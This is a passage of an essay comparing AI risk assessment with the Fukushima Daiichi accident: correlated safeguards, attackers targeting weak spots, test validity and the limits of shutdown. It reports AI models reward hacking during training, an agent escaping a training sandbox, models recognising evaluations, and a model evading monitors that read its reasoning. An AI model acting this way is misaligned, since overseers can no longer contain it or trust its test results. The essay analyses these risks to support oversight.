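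Fukushima Daiichi had several layers of protection, but one flood disabled most of them. The layers around an AI model might include its training to refuse dangerous requests, a monitor that checks its answers, and limits on what it can access. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, the same prompt may cause both to fail. Limits on access are more independent because they hold even if both fail.

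Critics can also contest a stated number. Tegmark objects to companies that only say they "feel good" about their safety, a claim outsiders cannot check. However, TEPCO's figures were suspiciously low, and nobody investigated them. Being able to dispute a number achieves little unless the developer must respond before releasing the model.

A regulator could partly address the problem by requiring developers to list the hazards they left out of the total and treating the risk from each as unknown rather than zero. This would not reveal hazards that nobody had thought of, but it could cover known ones, as tsunamis were to TEPCO's engineers.

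### Hazards that respond to defences

People who want to misuse an AI system look for whatever its safeguards do not cover, whereas building a sea wall does not make the next tsunami higher. In the water supply example, the safeguards failed on one request in 100, and the developer expected one serious attack per century. If someone publishes a prompt that always gets past the safeguards, the expected rate rises to one attack a year, even though the model is the same. If the prompt also hides the request from the monitor, the expected rate rises to ten a year.

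An average failure rate means less for an AI system than for a pump. A pump that fails once in 100 starts does not fail more often because someone has studied it, but attackers who find the request an AI system handles worst will repeat it, so that request matters more than the average one.

The AI system may also find gaps without help from its users. During reinforcement learning, a model that finds a way to score well without doing the task is rewarded, and further training reinforces the behavior. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. These differences strengthen the lesson of Fukushima, because attackers and models will seek out false assumptions that a tsunami would expose only by chance.

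AI also changes the conditions that an assessment takes as given. Building the Fukushima plant did not change how often great earthquakes occur off Japan, although TEPCO did increase the site's exposure by cutting down the bluff. A bank might estimate how often criminals successfully impersonate its customers by phone, using records from before AI could copy a voice cheaply. Once many people can copy voices, the old rate no longer applies. TEPCO reviewed the safety of its reactors every ten years, and an AI assessment on that schedule would soon be out of date.

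AI also has a short accident record. After roughly 15,000 reactor-years, researchers' estimates of the rate of core damage still differ by more than a factor of two. The most advanced AI models have existed for much less time, and experience with one model applies only partly to the next. Abilities that first appear in a new model have no accident record.

Unlike pumps and sea walls, models can also recognise when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this to increase as models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. It also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

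Suppose a model breaks a certain rule once in 1,000 tasks in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. In 10,000 tests, it should break the rule about ten times if it recognises none of them. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, testers will probably see no violations, and ordinary statistics would lead them to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The true rate is about three times that limit. More tests of the same kind would make the error worse by raising the testers' confidence without removing the cause. Good results are therefore weaker evidence when a model recognises tests, although recognition does not prove that it would behave worse elsewhere.

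### Where AI is easier to make safe

Other differences weaken the comparison with Fukushima. Developers can test an AI model far more often than engineers can test a sea wall, including under conditions that deliberately violate an assumption. They can therefore confirm quite low failure rates before release, if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

AI systems in wide use, like a large fleet of self-driving cars, produce many small failures that their developers can learn from. Regulators can therefore compare the calculated rate of common harms with the observed rate, which makes a numerical limit on those harms more practical for AI than for reactors. This comparison helps much less with a catastrophe that has no smaller version.

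An AI system can also be easier to stop than a reactor, whose fuel stays hot after shutdown. A model does nothing further once every computer running it has stopped. Companies can also stop work before a model exists. In late November 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

A developer can stop only the copies of a model that it controls. It can switch off a model on its own servers, although this may cause harm if hospitals or power grids depend on it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so its safety assessment has to be right about later misuse before release.
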